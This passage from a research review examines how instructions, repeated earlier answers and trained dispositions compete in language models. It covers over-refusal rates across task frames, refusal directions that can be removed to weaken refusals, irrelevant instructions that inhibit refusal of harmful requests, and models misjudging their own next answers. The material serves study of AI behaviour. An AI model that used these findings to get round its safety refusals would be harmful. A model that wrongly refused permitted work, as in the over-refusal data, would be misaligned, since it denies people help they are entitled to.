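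Llama 3.3 instead fell from 100% to 52%, which left an average gain of only 8 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's fall to noise in a small sample, but even a single set of 15 trials would rarely produce a 48-point drop by chance. The message does not specify when the forced answers end, so Llama may have treated "EU" as still required.

The inserted answers are also artificial in that a model might never have produced them itself. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined conversations in which models wrote every answer except the first. They estimated how likely a behaviour was to recur in the next answer if it had just occurred, and how likely it was to stay absent if it had not. These two probabilities add up to 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. The sum averaged 1.31 and was highest for refusal,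 at nearly 1.6.

However, Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so a model that answered each question in isolation would also tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. The effect faded when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation.

Editing the conversation history gives better evidence of cause and effect. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced models' own earlier answers with neutral text and replayed the user's messages. This improved later results slightly on average, but the effect varied widely between models and tasks, and some results got worse. A model's earlier answers therefore affect its later ones outside Camassa and Shiller's design too, though not always for the worse.

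### Varied answers and identical answers

Eleven of the 13 models followed task-based instructions more often than fixed-output ones. The two Llama models did the opposite. Without them, the average rate of following instructions is 39% for task-based and 15% for fixed-output ones, a wider gap than the 43% and 27% across all 13 models.

Task-based conditions differ from fixed-output ones in at least two ways. The model usually has to engage with the question, and its answers vary from one turn to the next. Camassa and Shiller separated these two factors in follow-up tests on three models. In one test, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", while every inserted answer was "economics". The model has to read the question, but its answers are single words. In the other, the model had to write one to three sentences about animals, whatever the question, while the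 inserted answers were about geography, or the reverse. The answers vary in this test, but the question is irrelevant to the task.

| Condition | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% | 39% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% | 43% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% | 57% |
| Write about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% | 69% |
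| Task-based average | 38% | 57% | 70% | 55% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, results for the classification task were close to those for fixed outputs, while sentences about random facts did at least as well as the task-based conditions. The researchers conclude that varied output helps models keep following the instruction and that engaging with the question matters little.

The conclusion fits two of the three models. Camassa and Shiller describe Llama 3.3 as too close to the ceiling to show a difference, but it followed the instruction at rates of 51% and 73% on random facts, far below its 99% on fixed outputs, so varied answers made it less likely to comply. The follow-up tests also don't separate the effect of variety from that of length, since the varied answers were sentences and the uniform ones were single words. Repeating one long paragraph in every turn, or using a different single word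 each time, would separate the two.

Competition can explain the result for Gemma and GPT-5.2. Identical answers make the pattern more salient, which strengthens the competing cue without changing the task cue.

Camassa and Shiller suggest a mechanism based on *induction heads*, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If every earlier answer was "The earth is flat", then once the model has written "The earth is", such a head promotes "flat". When the earlier answers vary, the head has much less to copy. The researchers propose that copying can dominate the output and suppress other computations, an effect they call "induction head toxicity".

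They cite Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) for this, but *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a different paper, about models that get stuck repeating themselves. Yin and Steinhardt studied how models learn tasks from examples, with no competing instruction. They disabled attention heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. In the models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as the heads carrying a representation of the task stayed in place. Disabling the task heads lowered accuracy substantially.

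That finding makes copying a less likely explanation for the task-based conditions. A series of French translations probably creates a representation of the task "translate into French", which competes with the instruction to translate into Russian. Davidson and colleagues found that adding two function vectors for the same task, one from instructions and one from examples, usually worked better than adding either alone. Adding an instruction vector and an example vector for opposing tasks would show how the two kinds of cue compete. Copying is still a plausible explanation for the fixed-output conditions, and disabling induction heads during Camassa and Shiller's test would check it directly.

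### Instructions that agree or disagree with a trained value

The sentences about helpfulness and the earth add a third influence to the conflict between instruction and pattern, because developers train models to be helpful and to state facts correctly. This training favours the instruction when the instruction is "I love being helpful" and the pattern is "I hate being helpful", and it favours the pattern when the two are swapped.

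Models followed the instruction to profess love for helpfulness in 32% of conversations and the instruction to profess hatred for it in 18%. The rates were 33% for true statements about the earth and 23% for false ones. The difference was far larger in Claude Opus 4.6, which followed 87% of instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that did not, counting values and facts together.

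Camassa and Shiller do not compare these rates with the rate in the neutral condition, "USA" against "EU", but it can be calculated from their averages. The five fixed-output conditions have equal numbers of trials, so subtracting the other four rates from the total for all five gives the neutral rate.

| Instruction | All 13 models | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with training | 32% (value), 33% (fact) | 87% |
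| Neutral (calculated) | about 30% | about 60% |
| Disagrees with training | 18% (value), 23% (fact) | 6% |

Across all the models, agreement with training hardly raised scores, while disagreement lowered them by between 7 and 12 points. For Opus, agreement did raise scores, and disagreement lowered them by about twice as much. People show a similar imbalance in the Stroop task. The neutral condition is a poor match, though, because it uses a single word or abbreviation where the others use whole sentences.

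Without Opus, the average gap falls from 12 points to 6. Eight of the 13 models had gaps of 4 points or less. Most of these eight almost never followed any fixed-output instruction, and Llama 3.3 almost always did, so their rates could differ only slightly between the conditions. Their small gaps are therefore not evidence of weak dispositions, and their log-probability margins might still differ between the conditions.

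The effect also depends on the response format. When the models had to express a liking or dislike for helpfulness in longer answers, the gap was 1 point for Opus, 48 for GPT-5.2 and −51 for Kimi K2, which followed the instruction to express dislike much better than the instruction to express liking. Opus had a gap of 81 points in the other format, which suggests that a model's attachment to helpfulness does not have one fixed strength.

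These results are consistent with the prediction that stronger dispositions interfere more, but they do not test it, because nobody measured the strength of the dispositions separately. Testing it would require comparing each model's probabilities of "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful" without an instruction or a pattern, and checking whether models with a larger difference also have a larger gap.

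The study also has no condition with zero inserted answers. Opus might decline to claim that the earth is flat even without a pattern to follow, in which case its low score would have little to do with repetition. This is hard to rule out because only an exact match counted as following the instruction, so a model that wrote the false sentence and then corrected it would have failed.

### Reasoning before answering

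Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without written reasoning, and it helped both of them considerably:

| Model | Fixed output, no reasoning | Fixed output, reasoning | Task-based, no reasoning | Task-based, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% or 17% | 64% | 57% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 68% | 4% | 60% |

The first cell has two values because the paper's tables differ. GPT-5.2's average without reasoning is 10% in two tables but 17% in the table on reasoning, for what appear to be the same conditions. Its average with reasoning is 64% in that table and 53% in a comparison of sampling methods. Reasoning still brings a large improvement if the closest two values, 17% and 53%, are used. The task-based crossover at 43 is attributed to the version with reasoning in the text, but to the version without reasoning in the tables. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 never fell to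 50%.

Reasoning fits the definition of control because it strengthens the instructed response against its competitor, but how it does so is less clear. A model that reasons about the instruction usually restates it just before answering, which makes the cue more recent and more frequent. Repeating the instruction before the last question might have the same effect.

Examples from Hermes-4 show different ways reasoning can fail. In a translation task with 43 inserted answers, the model noticed that the user had asked for Russian but decided this must have been a mistake because all the earlier answers were in French. In another case, the model was told to say "I hate being helpful". It concluded from its supposed earlier answers that its programming did not allow negative statements, so it gave the positive sentence. In both cases, the output follows from the reasoning.

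In the third example, after eight answers of "EU", the model's reasoning identified them as errors and settled on "USA" for every answer from then on, but the model still answered "EU". Such conflict between a correct plan and a repeated response would be expected under the theory of response competition, but the researchers do not report how often it happened.

Such failures also occur without a repeated pattern. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models logic problems with invented operators. On one set, Claude Sonnet 4 made 19 errors, and in 17 of them the written steps were correct but the final answer was wrong. The Hermes-4 example therefore cannot show on its own that the pattern overrode the plan.

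### Predicting the next answer

In a separate experiment on the fixed-output conditions, Camassa and Shiller asked each model just before the last question whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. On average, the models' predictions matched their next answers 83.5% of the time.

The models' prediction accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because they followed the instruction only 26.8% of the time after making a prediction. Always predicting the pattern would therefore have been right in 73.2% of cases. Some models did much better than this rule. Gemma-3 12B followed the instruction in 23% of cases and predicted nearly every answer correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right 82% of the time, compared with 42% for the rule. GPT-5.2 did worse than the rule, with 45% of its predictions right compared with 67%.

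Overall, models underestimated how often they would follow the instruction, predicting that they would in 14.3% of cases. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of cases but followed it in 93%. It may have based its predictions on the earlier answers in the conversation, which it treated as its own.

Making a prediction can also change a model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction 41% of the time normally and 14% after predicting, while GPT-5.2 went from 10% to 33%. GPT-5.2's gain is smaller if the 17% in the reasoning table is right. Across the 13 models, the average change is close to zero (−0.6 points from the table, although the text gives −2.6). Since a prediction becomes part of the context, some predictions may have been correct because the model followed what it had just written. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model knows its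 own tendencies.

### Conflicting examples inside the model

Camassa and Shiller measured only outputs. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) looks more closely at how models process contradictory evidence. In one of its two tasks, a question mark stands for an unknown operation. Most examples fit addition, such as 8 ? 6 = 14, but one fits subtraction, such as 7 ? 2 = 5. The model has to work out the operation and apply it to new numbers. In the other task, it has to learn what invented words mean.

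The examples conflict with one another, but no instruction or trained answer contradicts them. The four models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, performed close to chance without examples and were mostly right with consistent ones.

A single wrong example among four to eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, even though the prompts asked the models to think step by step. When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B used that example's operation in 81% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 71%. The drop in accuracy also depended on the wrong example's position in the list.

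Probes could detect both the correct and the incorrect operation in the early and middle layers. This is to be expected, because the researchers had trained the probes to recognise whether an operation appeared anywhere in the examples, and both did.

To see when a prediction formed, Jiao and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers. They changed the question so that the model had to name the operation. Neither operation had any appreciable probability until the late layers, where both rose together. In one set of results, the correct operation ended at 0.39 and the incorrect one at 0.22. The model therefore favoured the correct operation by less than two to one, although the examples favoured it by three to one. Counting only these two responses, the correct one has a 64% share and $p(1-p)$ is 0.23, close to the maximum.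 Response conflict was therefore high, unlike when Gemini confidently repeated a pattern.

The researchers also identified two groups of attention heads that seemed to contribute to the errors. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions and change their output sharply if the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, reduce their support for the correct answer when a wrong example is present. Disabling five to ten heads from either group improved performance by up to about 11%, whereas disabling random heads made it worse. These gains are relative, so 11% would add less than 7 points to an accuracy of 60%. In Qwen3-4B the gain was never more than 2%, so most of that model's errors must have other causes.

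In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads but only four of the 20 most vulnerable. Disabling the susceptible heads found with invented words also improved performance on the arithmetic task, by 3.8% on average across the models. The late stage, where the model settles on an answer, may therefore be partly shared between tasks, while the way it takes in conflicting examples seems more specific to each task.

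## When the task changes whether a model refuses

Camassa and Shiller put both demands in the prompt, pairing an instruction with a run of answers that contradicted it. Refusal is a trained disposition, and researchers can study it by keeping the text the same and changing the task. If a sentence about poison triggered refusal by itself, a model would refuse about equally often whether it was asked to translate the sentence, label its parts of speech or shuffle its words.

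### Refusal rates in twelve tasks

Maskey and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on twelve task frames, each a fixed instruction with a gap for a text. They filled the gaps with ordinary requests, safe requests that sound alarming, and harmful requests, producing 3,725 prompts. GPT-4o classified each response as an answer, a direct refusal, or an indirect refusal, in which the model offers something else instead of doing the task. A second judge, a Claude model, agreed with GPT-4o on 95.2% of the responses it rated.

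| Task | Benign prompts | Over-refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 49 | 18 | 36.7% |
| Judge the sentiment | 47 | 13 | 27.7% |
| Give keywords | 645 | 155 | 24.0% |
| Reply in a conversation | 186 | 17 | 9.1% |
| Draft a message | 186 | 12 | 6.5% |
| Continue the text | 186 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Label parts of speech | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the characters | 186 | 3 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 1 | 0.5% |
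| Decrypt a cipher | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Answer from a passage | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The twelfth task, rephrasing, has no rate because the researchers regard rewriting a harmful text as potentially harmful in itself.

The model refused to translate about 70 times as often as it refused to shuffle words, but the two tasks used different samples. Six tasks, including word shuffling, have 186 prompts each, presumably because they share the same texts, and their refusal rates range from 0.5% to 9.1%. The three highest rates come from other samples. Translation has only 49 prompts, so its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 51%, which is too wide to rank it above sentiment analysis. The interval for word shuffling ends at about 3%, so chance cannot explain the gap between it and translation. Part of that gap could arise because the translation texts were more alarming.

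The two zeros are weak evidence about the tasks, because Maskey and colleagues wrote separate texts for them, and the one cipher they print decodes to a string of harmless words ending in "red wine".

The rates also depend on how the researchers sorted the refusals. In an earlier count of five tasks, they treated 28 refusals to translate and 20 refusals to judge sentiment as over-refusals. The later table appears to count only 18 of those translation refusals and 13 of those sentiment refusals as over-refusals, and the rest as correct. This departs from their definition, which counts any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, however harmful the text. They also report over-refusal rates for three open-ended tasks, although they treat refusals of such tasks as defensible.

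### Why some tasks produce more refusals

LLaMA's refusal rates do not fit the idea that a model refuses when its output would repeat something harmful. LLaMA almost never refused to label parts of speech or shuffle the words, although both tasks require it to write out every word of the text. It refused to list keywords in 24% of cases, even though such a list repeats only a few words. When the texts were harmful, it refused to give keywords 61 times and never refused to label parts of speech, though the number of harmful prompts may differ between the two tasks.

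The important difference may be whether the task requires understanding the text. Translation, sentiment analysis and choosing keywords do, whereas shuffling does not, and labelling parts of speech needs little more than grammar. In the 1990 Stroop network, a task-demand unit made one pathway more responsive to its input. A task that requires meaning might also make a language model more responsive to alarming content, which would strengthen the refusal that competes with the task. Maskey and colleagues do not propose this explanation, and their data cannot confirm it because the instructions differ in other ways. Those for labelling and shuffling specify the output in detail, while the one for keywords is short and loose. The low refusal rates for labelling and shuffling could come from these more explicit task cues. Pairing a precise instruction with the keyword task, and a loose one with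 shuffling, would separate the two explanations.

The model may also mistake the text it has to process for its instructions. Hwang, Kim and colleagues report in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* that models get confused when this text resembles an instruction, even if the prompt explicitly distinguishes it from the task. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test that places harmless instruction-like text, such as editorial comments, inside reference material. They describe an inverse scaling law in models' robustness to such text.

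This problem could easily affect the refusal rates, since the texts come mainly from collections of requests. A model that declines to translate "how do I poison a rat?" may be declining to answer the question. It would still be showing a trained disposition to refuse, but choosing the wrong task would explain the error without a stronger tendency to refuse. Alarming texts that contain no request, such as a news report about a poisoning, would help distinguish a reaction to the content from a reaction to an embedded request.

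*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, also found that refusals depend on the task. It had 16 open models rate how offensive or how polite a text was, or judge whether one sentence follows from another. On average, the models wrongly refused 14.68% of the offensiveness ratings, 5.64% of the politeness ratings and 1.37% of the logical judgements. Two old Llama 2 models account for most of these refusals. Without them, the averages fall to about 5.1%, 1.7% and 0.04%, but the order of the tasks stays the same. The order is also the same for LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model that Maskey and colleagues tested, which wrongly refused 6.12%, 0.16% and 0.04%.

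However, the texts differed between tasks, and those chosen for offensiveness ratings were probably more offensive. These prompts also told the model to answer as someone of a particular race, gender, religion or disability status. On the offensiveness task, Gemma-2-9B refused 13.18% of the time with such a persona but almost never without one. The researchers identified refusals by stock openings such as "As an AI", so they also counted responses where a model declines because it has no personal opinions, which is a different disposition from declining harmful requests.

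The comparison between response formats is better controlled, because the researchers assigned the formats to the texts at random. Models refused more when they could answer freely than when they were told to give only a label. This agrees with the prediction that a more explicit task cue is more likely to override the trained disposition to refuse, but the label-only format also leaves the model no room to explain a refusal.

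### How training spreads refusal to harmless requests

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this spread to *refusal triggers*, the language left in a harmful training request after its openly harmful words are removed. For example, if many harmful requests in the training data asked for "step-by-step instructions", a model might learn to associate refusal with that phrase as well as with the harmful aims. The researchers found that activations for harmless requests were closer to those for such triggers when the requests were ones that models refused than when they were ones that models accepted.

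That result is a correlation, but experiments on the training data offer causal evidence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) varied the refusals in models' training data. Some contained a refusal statement, some only the reasons for declining, and some both. Models trained on reasons alone complied more often with harmless requests that look harmful, as did models trained on refusals specific to each request. This is closer to MacLeod and Dunbar's training experiment than most work on language models is, because it changes the disposition and keeps the test prompts the same.

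Triggers can explain why a harmless text leads to refusals, but they can't by themselves explain why the refusal rate changes with the task, because the text contains the same trigger in every frame. Either the wording of the frame also affects refusal, or the task changes how strongly the trigger affects it.

### Task and refusal in the layers

To see where the task and the refusal appear inside LLaMA, Maskey and colleagues measured how well its activations divide into groups. They used the *silhouette score*, which compares a prompt's average distance $a$ from the other members of its own group with its average distance $b$ from the nearest other group:

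$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. When the researchers grouped prompts by task, the score peaked at 0.45 in layer 12 of 32. When they grouped the prompts within each task by whether the model refused, it peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. If every prompt had the same score, 0.45 would mean that prompts were 55% as far from their own group as from the nearest other group, and 0.17 would mean 83%.

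The middle layers thus group prompts mainly by task, and a wrongly refused prompt still lies among other prompts for the same task. Refusal appears as a smaller but not negligible shift within that cluster. In the twelve-task data, the distance at layer 12 between the centres of a task's refused and answered prompts was about half the average distance between tasks.

All prompts for a task share the same instruction, so some of this pattern would appear regardless of what the model computed. Wording already made the early probe results hard to interpret, and it can also make activations cluster. Writing each task in several ways would show whether the clusters reflect the task or the template.

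The researchers also looked for attention heads that cause over-refusal. They copied the output of one head at a time from a prompt that the model answered into one that it refused. Even the most influential heads, all in late layers, changed the response in only 3 of 49 cases. No head changed any of 10 correct refusals, but 10 cases are too few to show that correct refusals are harder to change. Over-refusal probably depends on many heads together, whereas in the known-fact experiments in GPT-2, two heads accounted for most of the effect.

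Recognising harm and writing a refusal also seem to be separate steps, so a model may detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse in only one. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model whose refusals were uneven across languages. In the middle layers, the direction that indicates harm was nearly the same in English and several Indian languages. But when the model wrote a refusal, its activations moved in a different direction, mostly in late layers. Strengthening the harm signal at layer 10 initially raised the log-probability of refusal words by 1.7 nats, but this gain shrank in later layers and ended as a loss of 1.31 nats.

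The same could be true of tasks. LLaMA might produce an equally strong harm signal whether it is translating or shuffling an alarming text, but refuse only when translating. Alternatively, the signal might be weaker during shuffling because that task does not require the text's meaning. Measuring the signal in both tasks would show whether the task affects the choice of response or weakens the competing input before any refusal forms.

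### From one refusal direction to several

Much of this work responds to a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. As *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* summarises it, strengthening this direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can reduce refusals of harmful ones. The finding was attractive because it suggested a simple way to control refusal. In terms of response competition, the direction would represent the strength of the refusal response, whatever had activated it.

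Maskey and colleagues confirmed that a single direction affects refusals of harmful requests in LLaMA, but found that it matches over-refusals less well. Weakening the direction reduced correct refusals from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%, so correct refusals fell more. A method that took the task into account removed the over-refusals but still lowered correct refusals to 30%. Neither result supports the idea that correct refusals and over-refusals are fully separate inside the model.

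The researchers also computed a direction for each task and measured how much of the whole set a single direction could capture. The share would be 100% if all the directions were identical.

| Model | Over-refusals | Refusals of harmful requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 79.7% | 32.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.6% | 78.9% | 4.3 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.3% | 73.5% | 6.2 points |

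Only LLaMA shows a large difference. In Qwen and Gemma, one direction describes over-refusals nearly as well as it describes refusals of harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues also compared the average directions of the two types of refusal using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.90 in Gemma and 0.67 in LLaMA. Their main analysis, which used fewer tasks, gave 0.41 for LLaMA, so the separation depends on the data even within one model.

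The clustering result replicates better. Grouping by task gave peak silhouette scores of 0.55 in Qwen and 0.45 in Gemma, and grouping by refusal within a task again scored much lower. There is therefore good evidence that all three models organise their middle layers by task frame. The evidence for the stronger claim, that over-refusal takes a different direction in each task, comes mainly from LLaMA.

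Other research from 2026 refines the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that the directions for its eleven sets of refusals typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were almost unrelated. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a domain or style. The different directions mainly affected how a model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for clarification. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in a reasoning model depends jointly on the model's activations and the reasoning it writes before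 it answers.

A shared core is useful for testing the theory of response competition because it could be used to measure support for refusing. Researchers could check whether that support stays the same across tasks while the refusal rate changes. But if the prompt also changes which direction matters, measuring along one fixed direction may understate the support in some tasks.

### The same request in different frames

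While Maskey and colleagues changed what a model had to do with a text, Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, mostly kept the task the same and changed the circumstances of the request. The model had to deflect a claim with a rhetorical fallacy: pointing to someone else's wrongdoing, attacking the person who made the claim, or changing the subject. Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompts and collected 23,990 responses from four models. Two other models judged the responses and agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a response was a refusal.

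The table shows refusal rates for the two models that often refused. The other two, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, refused no more than 1.1% of the time in any frame.

| Frame | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| Teaching | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Model chooses among three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
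| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| No fallacy named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The last two rows provide the cleanest comparison because their prompts differ only in a sentence about running a political campaign. Adding that sentence raised GPT-5.5's refusal rate from 2% to almost 91%. The model had to write the same thing for a different purpose, and a developer might well want a model to be more careful about misleading voters. In the two-response illustration, the sentence would increase support for refusing without changing support for doing the task.

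The teaching frame changes both the stated purpose and the kind of output requested, which is now an example that helps students recognise a manipulative argument. Between 89% and 99% of the responses in this frame named the fallacy they contained, depending on the model. A labelled example is less useful for deceiving anyone, so the model may comply because the task is more acceptable, rather than because a strong task cue has overcome the same tendency to refuse. Kanke notes that the frames vary in role, format and stated intent together, and treats the result as an effect of the whole request.

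The results for Claude also fit poorly with a simple sum of supports. In the illustration, adding support for refusal shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever they start. But the political sentence shifted Claude's log-odds of refusal by about 2.3 when the prompt named a fallacy and by only about 0.2 when it did not. Part of this difference may come from averaging, because Claude refused personal attacks very often and the other two fallacies much less. It may also mean that a cue's effect depends on the rest of the request, in which case researchers could not measure the effect once and apply it everywhere.

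### How much the content matters

Kanke concludes that framing matters far more than content. The average refusal rate for a claim ranged from 19.3% to 30.3%, a spread of 11 points, while changing the frame could shift a single model's rate by nearly 100 points. But the average covers all four models, two of which hardly ever refused. In the other two, the rate for a claim must have ranged from about 38% to about 60%, a spread of roughly 22 points.

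Content had a clearer effect on Claude, which refused 54.3% of requests to deflect from true statements and 38.7% of requests to deflect from contested ones. In eight responses, it explicitly gave the truth of the claim as its reason for declining. These refusals are closer to a conflict between an instruction and a known fact than to a reaction to dangerous content.

The claims were all harmless, including that Tokyo is the capital of Japan, that the United States should abolish the Electoral College and that the Earth is flat. They therefore cannot show how much harmful content would matter. Kanke relates the result to the theory of refusal triggers, which holds that models react to the surface wording of a request. The political sentence could be such a trigger, but it also indicates the user's purpose, so an increase in refusals does not show that the models were reacting to wording alone.

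DeflectBench also shows why counting refusals can miss interference. About a quarter of Claude's responses contained the fallacy but weakened it with disclaimers, which Kanke calls *soft refusal*. When Claude could choose the fallacy, it refused outright in under 1% of cases but gave a soft refusal in 75.5%. Unlike a person in a Stroop experiment, who has to name one colour, a language model can do the task and object to it in the same answer. Such mixed answers may reflect response conflict, but training could also have taught Claude to add disclaimers as a separate habit. The two judges also agreed less on soft refusals (kappa 0.45) than on outright ones.

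When the models that often refused did comply, they followed the instruction less faithfully. Claude produced the fallacy named in the prompt 52.7% of the time, GPT-5.5 42.2%, and DeepSeek 99.6%. Substituting a milder fallacy would partly satisfy each demand. There are also more ordinary reasons for not producing the named fallacy. Claude sometimes pointed out that a claim was not a criticism, so it had no wrongdoing to redirect.

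### Instructions and examples that have nothing to do with harm

A prompt can change whether a model refuses without giving it any reason to comply. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that adding neutral instructions can reduce refusals of harmful requests in various types and sizes of model. This is consistent with competition, because extra instructions may strengthen a model's general tendency to follow instructions. But they also make the prompt longer and less like the harmful requests in safety training, which could weaken the disposition to refuse without strengthening a competing tendency. Testing neutral text of the same length that contains no instructions would help separate these explanations.

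The researchers computed sets of directions related to refusal, harm and instructions from the activations of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. These sets contained partly overlapping information about harm and instructions. The neutral instructions also shifted the geometry of refusal. When they were present, steering with a direction computed from prompts without them was not enough to restore refusal. Steering with instruction-related directions did restore it, even though those directions were unrelated to refusal.

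If the added instructions had only lowered activity along a fixed refusal direction, raising that activity again should have restored refusal. It didn't, which suggests that the context changes how the model represents refusal. This is consistent with the finding that over-refusals in LLaMA lie within task-specific clusters. The success of the instruction-related directions is harder to interpret. Steering may simply have cancelled the effect of the added instructions if it removed their pattern of activity. But if adding that pattern restored refusal, the result would be evidence against the idea that following instructions competes directly with refusing.

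In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) found that examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests made some models more likely to refuse a later harmful request, but had little or no effect on other models.

### Failed refusals as a loss of control

The studies of task frames and directions describe when refusals occur and where they appear, but explain little about what kind of process produces them. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed refusal in psychological terms, as a shift from monitoring and evaluation to planning and executing procedures. This account differs from that of Maskey and colleagues in a way that matters for the theory as a whole: it treats refusal as an act of control, whereas they treat over-refusal as an unwanted response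 that interferes with a task.

The method starts with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at any one time. Sun, Lu and colleagues grouped features that responded to similar texts into *parcels*, named after the regions into which neuroscientists divide the cortex. They chose 270 parcels for Gemma2-2B. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then named and described each parcel based on the texts that activated it most strongly.

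The researchers compared the parcels when models refused harmful requests and when they complied. Refusals activated the "Legal-Moral Evaluation" parcel far more, along with "Privacy and Refusal Engine". Compliance activated "Concrete Action Processing" and "Illicit Behaviour Processing". Refusals also had stronger coupling between the parcel for negative motivation and the one for negation and self-reference, while compliance had stronger coupling between the parcel for plans and the one for procedural guidance.

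However, the researchers took these activations from the model's answers. A typical refusal contains "I", "cannot" and a remark about law or ethics, while a typical harmful answer contains a series of steps. Features that respond to negation should therefore be more active in refusals, and features that respond to procedures should be more active in harmful answers, even if the model did no monitoring before it began to write. The labels may describe the content of the answer rather than the process that led the model to refuse or comply.

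The same problem affects the detector that Sun, Lu and colleagues built from these differences. It distinguished refusals from compliance almost perfectly, with an average score of about 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they say that it classifies finished answers and does not predict them, and most readers could also tell a finished refusal from a set of instructions. The detector would show that the parcels reveal more than the text only if it outperformed a classifier given only the text, or worked before the first word of the answer.

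The labels have some independent support. The descriptions predicted which parcels would be active on new texts more accurately than random groupings or keywords did, and three people checked a sample of 60 descriptions. This is evidence that a parcel called "Legal-Moral Evaluation" responds to legal and moral language, but it does not show that the parcel evaluates anything, let alone that it detects a conflict between refusing and complying.

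Steering provides stronger evidence that the parcels affect the output. Strengthening those associated with refusal and weakening those associated with compliance raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%. But the result would be the same if the parcels only made the model more likely to write typical refusal phrases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that steering towards refusal also makes models refuse more harmless requests. A control process should strengthen refusal only when a request calls for it, so testing for one would require harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

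The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Most of the detailed results came from Gemma2-2B, which Sun, Lu and colleagues treat as a pretrained model without instruction tuning. Refusal in such a model is at most a weak form of the disposition that post-training creates. Detection results were similar in the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B, where a failure to refuse is more plausibly a failure of safety training. But the harmful requests in both models came without a competing task such as translation, so the study does not show what happens when a legitimate task conflicts with a trained refusal.

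Recording the parcels' activity at the last token of the prompt would make the psychological reading easier to test. At that point the model has processed the whole request but written nothing, so words in the answer cannot activate the features. The reading would have some support if the parcels for moral evaluation were more active before refusals than before compliance with equally harmful requests. Evidence of conflict monitoring would also require a signal that is strongest when refusal and compliance are about equally likely.

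## Whether models register a conflict and act on it

A signal that is strongest when two responses are about equally likely would be only half of conflict monitoring, because the signal also has to raise control. A language model that monitors conflict would have to meet two conditions:

1. Some quantity in its activations rises and falls with response conflict.
2. That quantity causes a later change in processing that favours the task. Raising it artificially should make the model follow the task more often, and removing it should do the opposite.

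*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes metacognition as a loop between monitoring and control. It adds that language model researchers often use the word more loosely, for anything from confidence scores to comments on an output.

As with task information, decoding a conflict from a model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) compared the direction in a model's activations that detects a state such as uncertainty with the direction that changes the model's behaviour. In three model families, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, at 78 to 83 degrees apart.

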